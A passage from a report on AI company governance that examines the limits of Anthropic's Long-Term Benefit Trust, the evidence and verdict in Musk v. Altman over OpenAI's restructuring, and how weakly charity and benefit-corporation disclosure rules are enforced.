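If the committee refuses, the existing fourth director stays. If that director sides with the newcomers, the board could vote four to three to delay the release, and could also dismiss the chief executive. Otherwise, the release goes ahead by the same margin.

Even if the trust won, the founders could appeal to the employees and overrule it, according to Mowshowitz. That could take a while, because Delaware law normally requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholders' meeting, unless the charter lets the holders act by written consent. In the meantime, the new directors could order more tests, and the results might change some minds.

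The founders could also threaten to resign. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls that after OpenAI's board fired Altman, employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's trustees would face seven founders rather than one chief executive.

The trust's biggest practical problem is that it acts slowly. A company can release a model within days of deciding to, whereas the trust went more than four months without replacing Kreps. If it removed three directors without successors ready, the founders' side would dominate the remaining board. The trustees would need a list of willing candidates before any dispute began, and nobody outside the trust knows whether they keep one.

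### Is it an independent check?

Anthropic has a reasonable case that the trust is a real check on the company. The trustees own no stock, choose their own successors and can replace three directors even if everyone else objects. Few companies have given outsiders this much power. The trustees can also have influence without using it, since a chief executive who knows they can change the board has a reason to listen to them.

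The most damaging objection to the trust is that investors can override it. This makes it a weaker check than it looks, and for three years outsiders could not find out how many investors had to agree. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. It expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement and meant the override for exceptional cases. That is a good reason to have an override but not to keep the required percentages secret, because the investors who might use it could presumably see them already.

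On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic writes that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Only the word "generally" allows for the shared fourth seat and any override, so an investor who read only the cover would overestimate the trust's power.

Critics also complain that the trust does not have to report to the public. It has no equivalent of Form 990 and does not even have to publish a list of trustees, so Kingston and loops had to piece together its membership and appointments from press releases, a LinkedIn post and inference. The prospectus improved on this, but it is Anthropic's account, not the trustees'. There is no public record of the trustees rejecting a director, giving a warning or trying to change a decision. Some of this secrecy is defensible, because management may tell trustees more if their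 advice stays confidential. But publishing an annual list of members, vacancies and votes would not endanger those conversations.

The trustees probably depend on Anthropic for most of what they know. According to Popular AI, the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic says they advise the board and leadership as well as elect directors, so they have regular contact with the company, and they are entitled to advance notice of certain major actions. But if managers played down a bad test result, the trustees would have to learn of it from a director or an employee. OpenAI's safety committee has a similar weakness, although its chair has a written right to attend the business's board meetings.

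Another doubt is whether the trust has enough expertise in AI safety. Matheny and Christiano, whom critics regarded as its two AI safety experts, had both left by the spring of 2024. Kingston thinks the later trustees represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well, though he notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The directors the trustees chose fit that description. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is known for work on AI safety, though Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them.

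Anthropic has also given different audiences reassurances that are hard to reconcile. In TIME, its general counsel, Brian Israel, recalls investors and customers asking him in November 2023 whether Anthropic could suffer a crisis like OpenAI's. He told them it could not. His answer reassured anyone worried about a sudden change of leadership, but it might have disappointed people who want the trust to be able to stop the company.

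On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei pledged to take as long as necessary to train and release models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The trustees could use this pledge as a public standard to hold him to, but they have not said how they would judge whether he had kept it.

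For the next few years, the trust is best understood as a limited check that works mainly through persuasion. It can replace three directors, but needs a founder's cooperation or a sympathetic fourth director to do more. It has never publicly opposed the founders, which may mean that they have behaved well, that disagreements stayed private, or that the trustees doubted they would win.

Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share and the employees' Class E stock expire. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which makes hostile takeovers harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. By then, trustees will have been choosing their successors for years. They would hold more power over the company than anyone else, and it is not known who could remove them.

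## What lawsuits brought out that the filings had not

OpenAI's leaders have had to answer questions under oath about how they ran a charity. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the organisation, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in August 2024. In *Musk v. Altman*, his lawyers obtained emails, private notes and financial details that OpenAI had never put in a tax return.

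### The claims and the verdict

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. When a charity accepts a gift for a specific charitable purpose, the law may treat the charity as a trustee that must use the gift for that purpose. Musk said he had donated on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.

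By November 2024 the complaint had 26 claims, many of them about competition, and Musk's AI company, xAI, had joined him as a plaintiff. *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, left OpenAI free to continue its conversion during the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, because Musk had emails about OpenAI's altruistic aims but no contract or gift document. In January 2026 she sent the core claims to trial, in a ruling FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

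Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also sought damages of up to $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, though Reuters gives $150 billion.

The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, WMOT (2026) reported. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The cut-off dates were therefore August 2021 and August 2022. The cut-off for a claim he added later, that Microsoft had aided the breach, was November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

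The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on 20 May. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal analysis, explains that the verdict form told jurors who found a claim had been filed too late not to go on to decide whether OpenAI had broken the trust. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk said the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". The verdict supports neither statement, because the jury decided only whether Musk had sued in time.

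Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A losing party normally can't appeal until the whole case ends, and his competition claims are still pending, so on 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By August Gonzalez Rogers had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. xAI's appeal is in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

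An appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have known enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported the jury's view that she "was prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, which is unusual and adds some uncertainty. Shari Diamond, a law professor, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court.

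### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

On 12 May Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Altman held $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. He had already sold his shares in Reddit. Altman owns no direct equity in OpenAI, so his outside investments are the clearest way for him to profit from its contracts.

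Helion is the most serious case. It has no revenue, so a contract with a customer as large as OpenAI could greatly affect its value. A 10% rise in that value would add $170 million to Altman's stake. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's stake in Helion Energy draws scrutiny* (2026) reports that he testified to spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. He also chaired Helion's board for much of that time, and left it in March 2026.

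Altman's stake in Cerebras, a chip maker, has received more attention than it deserves. OpenAI's computing deal with the company was worth $10 billion, but his stake was worth only $3.2 million. If the deal had doubled Cerebras's value, he would have gained less than a thousandth of the $4 billion fortune that Forbes attributes to him.

None of these deals appeared in OpenAI's tax returns, and they probably did not have to, because OpenAI's business, not the charity, appears to have signed them. Even if the charity had signed them, insiders' share of Helion's votes might have been below Schedule L's 35% threshold. Altman's stake was about 31% of Helion's reported value of $5.4 billion, although his share of the votes may differ. OpenAI may therefore have been correct to answer "No" to every Schedule L question for 2024, the year it made deals with both Helion and Reddit.

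The terms the attorneys general published did not reveal the investments either. Paragraph 16 of the California memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish its directors' holdings. Bonta's office may have asked for them privately. OpenAI Group's board could also leave Altman's investments out of its biennial statements.

A stock market listing would probably make some of these deals public. A prospectus normally has to describe transactions from about the past three years that exceed $120,000 and in which a director or executive has a material interest. The rules generally disregard a holding below 10% in the other company, so investors might read about Helion but not Cerebras. Reddit's listing did something similar in 2024, when its SEC filings showed that Altman's shares were worth more than $600 million, two years before Molo raised them in court.

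### What Altman said about recusals

Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement in 2024, and that he did not sign it. He also said that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and that he had vouched for the deal.

Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations with Reddit. Altman replied that the board had to approve the final terms and that he had other people in the room. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

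By Altman's account, he recommended Helion to the board and was present for the Reddit talks. He recused himself more fully from the final decisions than from the earlier stages, when OpenAI was choosing whom to deal with. Directors often have outside investments, and a board can properly approve a deal if the director with the conflict discloses it and the others decide. Board minutes could show what the other directors knew about Altman's stakes, but Reuters reports only his testimony.

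The House Oversight Committee had asked Altman about OpenAI's conflict policies the week before Molo showed the list.

### Records of the restructuring

Unlike the attorneys general's documents, Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 order gives figures for the old caps on investors' profits. A representative of OpenAI testified that the cap on the for-profit partnership it formed in 2019 was "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after profits reached that cap.

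The order, as published by FindLaw, also gives limits for Microsoft's main investments:

| Year | Microsoft invested | Limit on its return |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |

These figures bear on whether 26% of OpenAI Group was a fair exchange for the charity's old rights. The total of the caps in October 2025 is still unknown because OpenAI kept raising money after 2019. Suppose it was $500 billion, twice the figure in the testimony, and OpenAI paid out $1 trillion over its lifetime. The charity would have received at least $500 billion under the old arrangement, but would receive about $260 billion under the new one, before dilution and without the warrant. If the caps were that low, the charity could lose from the exchange even if OpenAI were not extraordinarily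 successful. The attorneys general may have known all this, but the order came out 11 weeks after the restructuring closed.

In February 2022, Altman shared plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is the tax-law term for a charity serving private interests, and a charity can lose its tax exemption for too much of it. OpenAI did not publish a plan to end the charity's control until December 2024, and charities do not have to report such plans on Form 990. A critic could take the 2022 plan as evidence that OpenAI's leaders saw a conflict between the business and the charity's legal duties, but it could equally mean that they were trying to comply with the law.

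OpenAI's representative also testified that the nonprofit moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed, and all its employees, to the for-profit business after creating it in 2019. The only sign of this in the charity's tax return for that year was the sharp fall in spending.

Brockman's private notes were among the evidence. In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose. He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could suggest an intention to deceive, but she made no finding that Brockman had lied. He wrote them while the founders were arguing about several possible structures, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit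 subsidiary until 2019.

In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that its researchers could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### The 2023 dismissal

The lawsuit added less about why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, and Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, told the jury that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman". The defence answered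 that all the documents and every other important witness corroborated Altman's account.

Musk's claims were about promises made to him years before the board dismissed Sam Altman, so neither side needed to establish whether the board had been right. Gonzalez Rogers's January order covers OpenAI's history since 2015 but does not mention the dismissal. OpenAI also had no duty to explain the dismissal in its tax return.

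The table compares the court evidence with what the three kinds of routine record had shown. For the biennial statement, it lists only what the law would require.

| Evidence from the lawsuit | Form 990 | Attorneys general's published documents | Biennial PBC statement | Likely to appear later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners | Not shown, and not required | Not shown | Not required | Partly, in a prospectus |
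| Helion, Reddit and Cerebras deals | Not shown, and probably not required | Not shown | Not required | Partly, in a prospectus |
| 2022 plan to end the nonprofit's control | Not shown, and not required | Not shown | Not required | No |
| Limits on investors' profits | Their existence but not the amounts | Not shown | Not required | Possibly, in a prospectus |
| Testimony on the 2023 dismissal | Dates but not reasons | Not shown | Not required | No |

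### Who may sue to enforce a charity's purpose

Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees. The judges recognised that an attorney general could not police every charity alone. They also wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public, so a person cannot sue merely as a concerned citizen.

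A donor may have a special interest if the gift came with conditions. One donor paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the money was to go to another medical school if UCLA broke the gift's terms. The donor said that UCLA had not hired anyone qualified for the post. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California court let the donor sue.

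Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code limits who can sue over self-dealing, meaning a charity's transactions with its directors. The attorney general can sue, and so can the charity itself or a current member, director or officer if the attorney general is also a party to the case. Donors are not included. Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis had both left OpenAI years earlier, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed their self-dealing claim in March 2025. The evidence about Altman's investments came out 14 months later, too late for the court to decide under that claim whether they were lawful.

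Anyone else needs the attorney general's permission to sue as a relator, in the state's name. Bonta's office denied Musk that permission in April 2025. In the letter, quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), supervising deputy attorney general Caitlin Noble wrote that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome but that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use". Musk had tried to buy the assets two months earlier. MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that when he asked the office to reconsider, Noble replied that the law provided no basis for that and that she was answering only "as a courtesy".

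Under these rules, few people could sue over the next conflict of interest at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation's directors are the most obvious candidates, but most also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano and Kolter do not, so a lawsuit by either would be more plausible, though they would have to accuse colleagues they meet regularly. A court might also apply Delaware law instead of these rules.

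### How the judge treated Musk's standing

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue even as a donor. Part of the dispute was about the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law that judges often follow. Under the second edition, people who created a charitable trust could not enforce it on that basis alone, but under the third edition they can. Gonzalez Rogers found that California courts follow the newer version, so Musk had standing both as the trust's creator and because of his special interest in it.

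OpenAI also pointed out that most of Musk's money had reached it through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction, but the sponsor owns the money and the donor can only recommend where it goes. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a donor lost a case about the fees on such an account. Gonzalez Rogers found that case different because Musk was suing over how the final recipient had used his gifts, and the sponsors had followed his recommendations. Ruling otherwise, she wrote, would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

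She also rejected the argument that a Delaware charity falls outside California's rules on who can sue. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and mostly operated there. OpenAI chose not to contest this point with Bonta's office in 2025, so her ruling also somewhat supports his authority.

Whether Musk had created a trust was a separate question from whether he had standing. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can, and Gonzalez Rogers left it to the trial to decide which kind Musk had made. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, was sceptical, telling Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract could not control a nonprofit's decision to convert.

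The ruling may encourage other donors, but it comes from one trial judge, and no appeals court has reviewed it. Musk was also a co-founder with years of emails about the charity's purpose, whereas someone who gave $500 through a website would have much more trouble proving that the gift came with a condition.

Anthropic has no donors who could sue as Musk did, because it raised its money from investors. Its stockholders would have to sue under PBC law, which requires plaintiffs to own a minimum stake and gives directors strong protections.

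### Court evidence and routine disclosure

A lawsuit's main advantage over a tax return is that the other side chooses the questions. OpenAI's officers are not cross-examined about a column left blank in a return. Litigation brought out Brockman's notes, which OpenAI would never have volunteered, and required Altman to explain his recusals to a hostile lawyer under oath.

Evidence from a lawsuit can also be used after the case ends. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition used such evidence when it asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. In a coalition statement, Teri Olle, who directs one of the member groups, said that a "high-profile lawsuit" was "unearthing new evidence" of OpenAI's disregard for its nonprofit status. Bonta has more time to act than Musk had, because California law generally gives the attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust.

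Litigation is slow. Molo showed the list of Altman's investments 21 months after Musk sued, and by then OpenAI had already filed its tax return for 2024, the year of the Helion and Reddit deals. The court evidence came out later than the return but was much more informative.

The verdict also showed that donors who rely on routine disclosure may lose the right to sue while they wait for better evidence. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for OpenAI's capped-profit company in August 2018, and OpenAI announced the company in March 2019. Musk argued that this information was too vague to show how much the nonprofit was giving up, but the jury found that he had waited too long to sue.

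The case also depended on Musk's ability to pay for a fight with OpenAI and Microsoft that lasted almost two years, which few donors could have done. He also runs a competitor, and OpenAI calls the case "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. His motives do not make the emails less genuine, but they do affect which emails his lawyers looked for. A plaintiff mainly worried about safety would probably have asked more about model releases and the Safety and Security Committee.

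Much of the material remains secret. The public version of OpenAI's (2025) motion to avoid a trial is redacted. In January Gonzalez Rogers granted the parties' joint request to seal documents, many of which she considered irrelevant to the motions before her. She said she would reconsider if they became trial exhibits.

The next stage may reveal less. The remaining claims concern competition, and Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about them. In July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate those claims and any others without a final judgment, according to MLex (2026). The talks are confidential, and Proctor must tell the court only whether they took place and whether the parties settled.

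## How often these rules are followed and enforced

OpenAI and Anthropic are too small and too closely watched a sample to show how well these rules work in general. There are broader counts for charities and benefit corporations, though some are ten years old.

### IRS examinations

The IRS examined 889 returns on Form 990 and its two shorter versions in the year to September 2025, according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026). It received about 1.8 million returns from exempt organisations in the same period, so it examined roughly one for every 2,000 filed.

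However, the two figures cover different forms. The 1.8 million includes returns from private foundations, issuers of tax-exempt bonds and others, whose examinations the IRS counts separately. Adding those examinations brings the total to about 1,550, or one for every 1,200 returns. The 1.8 million also includes the short electronic notices that small charities file, which contain very little for an examiner to check.

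The IRS is probably more likely to examine the OpenAI Foundation than the average charity, because it does not choose returns purely at random and few charities report a rise in assets like the Foundation's in 2025. But the public might never hear of an examination, because examinations are confidential and the IRS publishes totals without names. According to OpenAI, California's attorney general left questions about the charity's tax exemption to the IRS in April 2025. It is not publicly known whether the IRS took them up.

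Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), an article by a law firm, gives the percentage change in examinations for each year. Working back from the 2025 total produces these figures:

| Year to September | Forms 990, 990-EZ and 990-N examined |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,725 |
| 2017 | 2,375 |
| 2018 | 2,004 |
| 2019 | 1,335 |
| 2020 | 1,417 |
| 2021 | 1,383 |
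| 2022 | 1,343 |
| 2023 | 1,029 |
| 2024 | 666 |
| 2025 | 889 |

Examinations rose 33% in 2025, but from the lowest count of the decade, and the total is still about a third of its 2016 level. Fox Rothschild links the increase to the Trump administration's interest in exempt organisations, which the firm thinks has moved from educational institutions to left-leaning groups and those formed by political opponents. If that is the reason, the increase does not mean the IRS is paying more attention to conflicts of interest or to charities that control businesses.

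The IRS also examines few private foundations. It examined 77 returns in the group that includes Form 990-PF. Reclassifying the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation would subject it to stricter rules on insiders, but the IRS would not necessarily check whether it followed them.

The IRS lost 31,273 employees between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of its workforce, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the agency. New hires reduced the net loss to 28%. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) puts the loss among revenue agents, who carry out examinations, at about 33%. The division that oversees exempt organisations lost 723 jobs, or 32%, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*.

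Most of the division's losses came early. The Tax Adviser's *Revenue agents who conduct audits lead IRS job losses* reports that an earlier TIGTA review had already put the losses at 694 people. The division also oversees pension plans and government bodies, so neither figure counts charity examiners alone.

Examinations rose while examiners were leaving. Some of the 2025 examinations probably began before the departures, and the IRS may also have chosen simpler cases. The count for the year to September 2026 will be a better test of the departures' effect. TIGTA did not validate the IRS staffing data it relied on, and it has left the effect on the agency's work to a later audit.

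### State charity offices

Attorneys general can pursue matters that the IRS doesn't, but many have almost no staff to do so. In 2016, nearly a third of US states and territories had the equivalent of less than one full-time lawyer or staff member overseeing charities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Many States Don't Have a Full-Time Charity Regulator, Report Says* (2016).

That figure comes from *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), a study by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School. One of its authors was from the New York attorney general's office and another had retired from California's. Lott and her co-authors call the study the first systematic analysis of how states oversee charities. They reviewed the laws of 56 jurisdictions, surveyed every state and territory office with authority over charities, and conducted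 interviews.

The offices acted most often on fundraising abuses, followed by trust enforcement and governance problems. OpenAI's restructuring falls into the last two categories. The NonProfit Times reported from the preliminary findings that staffing had been stable since the Great Recession, but that the offices had not caught up with fundraising on the internet and social media. Such an office would have trouble judging whether a charity had properly supervised the release of an AI model.

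A later analysis of the same survey compared each state's staff with the number of public charities there. States that split authority between offices had more staff per charity, on average, than states that did not. The Urban Institute also found that staffing was related to the breadth of an office's outreach and enforcement. But its *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* acknowledges that the data do not include the strength or amount of enforcement. An office that had sent one warning letter about governance could therefore look much like one that had sued ten charities.

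The survey is now ten years old. Its sponsors updated their collection of state laws in 2019 and held another symposium in 2021, according to the Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project*, but no newer national count of staff or enforcement actions seems to exist.

Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring with the help of a law firm and a financial adviser, which most of these offices could not have done. Both Delaware and California obtained the right to hire experts at OpenAI's expense, and the same right would be very useful to an office with the equivalent of half a full-time regulator. But OpenAI agreed to this when it needed the two states not to oppose its restructuring, and a charity that wants nothing from its attorney general has no reason to agree to pay for experts to supervise it.

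### Benefit reports

Companies seem to follow the rules on benefit reports much less often than the rules' supporters expected. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) tested the claim that benefit corporations are more transparent than ordinary companies. Murray studied every benefit corporation formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. He chose those states because their benefit corporation laws were already in effect and they made formation dates freely available.

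Of the 123 companies in his sample, 23 had closed or merged. In July 2014 he searched every page of the websites of the 76 active companies that had one, and tried to contact the other 24. He did this within a week because he worried that word would spread and companies would rush to write reports to satisfy him.

Of the 100 active companies, eight had a report. Murray had pessimistically expected 30 to 60. Two of the companies without websites admitted they had never written one, and 22 did not reply. Leaving out those 22 would raise the rate only to about 10%, and he thought it fairer to include them because companies without websites must give the report to anyone who asks.

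Some companies probably failed to report because they didn't know the law. One said it had not written a report because it was still testing its business and had no revenue, but the law makes no exception for that. Most states with such laws had also set no specific penalty for failing to report. Where the only remedy was a lawsuit, normally only stockholders could sue, not customers.

The study's sample was small and came from the first years of a new type of company, and many of the firms may have been barely operating. Murray expected compliance to improve, partly because he had been telling people about his results. His figure is therefore not a sound estimate for 2026, especially for a company worth $1 trillion.

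A much larger study found the same general problem. Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, looked for reports on the websites of 1,530 companies identified by Minnesota and by B Lab, the nonprofit that promotes these laws. Most had published no report, and many had no website. The excellent reports came from companies that had focused on social responsibility before they became benefit corporations, or that had held B Lab's certification. The results are not exactly comparable with the 2014 count because the companies came from different lists. If B Lab's list included Delaware companies, some of the companies that published no report had broken no rule.

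Later research has paid more attention to the quality of reports. In *Mandatory ambiguity*, Lucas, Scheve and Gehman (2026) collected every mandatory report that Minnesota's benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2024. They developed a five-dimension scale and used a large language model to score each report on it. They found that B Lab's certification made reports longer and better, which suggests that a private certifier can get better reports from companies than the statute does. The study covers only filed reports, so it cannot measure how many companies filed nothing. *Sustainable but Not Accountable* (2025) found that disclosure was generally of low quality in Italy, where benefit corporations must also report.

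Lawsuits are unlikely to make up for gaps in enforcement. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that courts will defer to a benefit corporation accused of giving too little weight to its purpose as much as they defer to an ordinary company accused of giving too little weight to profit. A missing report is easier to prove than bad judgement, but someone with a right to sue must still decide that the case is worth the expense.

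### The missing count for Delaware

Nobody can repeat these studies for Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, because public benefit corporations there have to give their statements only to stockholders. The state has no file of statements to search, and a company that posts none on its website may still be following the law.

A researcher could find out how many companies owe a statement. NYU Law (2026) describes the Corporate Census, a database run by Andrew Verstein of UCLA that has made it easier to compare the number of such companies in different jurisdictions. How many of them sent a statement is not known. To find out, the researcher would have to own stock in each company, and most private companies do not sell shares to outside researchers. Asking companies for their statements would produce a biased sample, since those with good statements would be the most willing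 to share them.

Someone could do a small count of compliance among listed Delaware PBCs by buying one share in each, holding it for two years and seeing what reports arrived. The count would include Anthropic, and the shares could cost less than $1,000 in total if there were ten companies with prices near Anthropic's. It would not include OpenAI Group until that company lists.

Delaware's legislators chose the state's reporting rules for public benefit corporations over objections. B Lab's policy director told Murray in 2013 that the rules were weaker than B Lab wanted, because companies report less often and do not have to post or file anything. Colorado copied much of Delaware's law but kept its reporting rules closer to B Lab's model.

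### Blue Cross of California

A single case can produce a very large result, whatever the average enforcement rate. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that OpenAI's critics cite as a precedent, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, pressed it to compensate the public. In 1996 Blue Cross completed a deal that endowed two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with more than $3 billion.

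OpenAI's case is similar. Both nonprofits moved their business into a subsidiary years before the state settled what charity should receive. Both cases ended in negotiation, and the charitable side took its payment largely in the company's stock, so its wealth depended on the business it was supposed to control or be independent of. The OpenAI Foundation's initial stake was worth roughly 40 times what the two California foundations received.

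OpenAI's main objection to the comparison with the health insurance cases was that its charity was not converting. The "successful conversion into a Delaware public benefit corporation" that NYU Law refers to was a change in the legal form of OpenAI's business, and the charity remained a charity. The health insurance cases also relied on special statutes, as OpenAI pointed out, whereas the attorneys general had only general charity law to use against OpenAI.

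The price was easier to check in the Blue Cross case than in OpenAI's, because WellPoint's shares already traded on a stock exchange and outsiders had a market value to debate. OpenAI had no listed shares, and the total of its old profit caps is still secret.

The most important difference between the two cases is that money could replace much of what Blue Cross did as a charity, but not a nonprofit's control over OpenAI. A foundation with $3 billion can pay for clinics and health research, which is close to what a charitable health insurer was for. But an independent foundation couldn't delay one of OpenAI's models, however much it gave in grants. Blue Cross is therefore a good precedent for making a nonprofit pay for assets it has moved, but a poor one for supervising a business that the charity still controls.

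Blue Cross is also one case, and people remember it because the state won so much. Conversions in which charity received little are cited less, so Blue Cross is not evidence of how often regulators succeed.

### Explanations for low enforcement

A low count of examinations or lawsuits could mean that most organisations follow the rules. Many charities have simple finances and careful treasurers, and an examiner would find nothing wrong. Deterrence could also keep the count low. The penalty for filing Form 990 late is minor, but losing tax exemption could ruin a charity, so even a small risk of that may keep directors honest.

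A lack of enforcement cases could mean either that organisations comply or that regulators neglect to enforce the rules. To tell which, someone has to check organisations whether or not a regulator has pursued them, as Murray did. He could find no report for 92 of the 100 early benefit corporations he checked in four states, which rules out widespread compliance among such companies there. No comparable study exists for the accuracy of charities' tax returns. The IRS could produce one by examining a random sample and publishing how many returns had errors and what the errors were.

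Private settlements are even harder to count. OpenAI gave up its plan to end the charity's control after talks with two attorneys general, neither of whom had sued. A count of California's charity lawsuits would leave out those talks and the memorandum that followed. It might include the state's November 2026 lawsuit because a charity is one of the defendants, although press accounts mention no claim under charity law.
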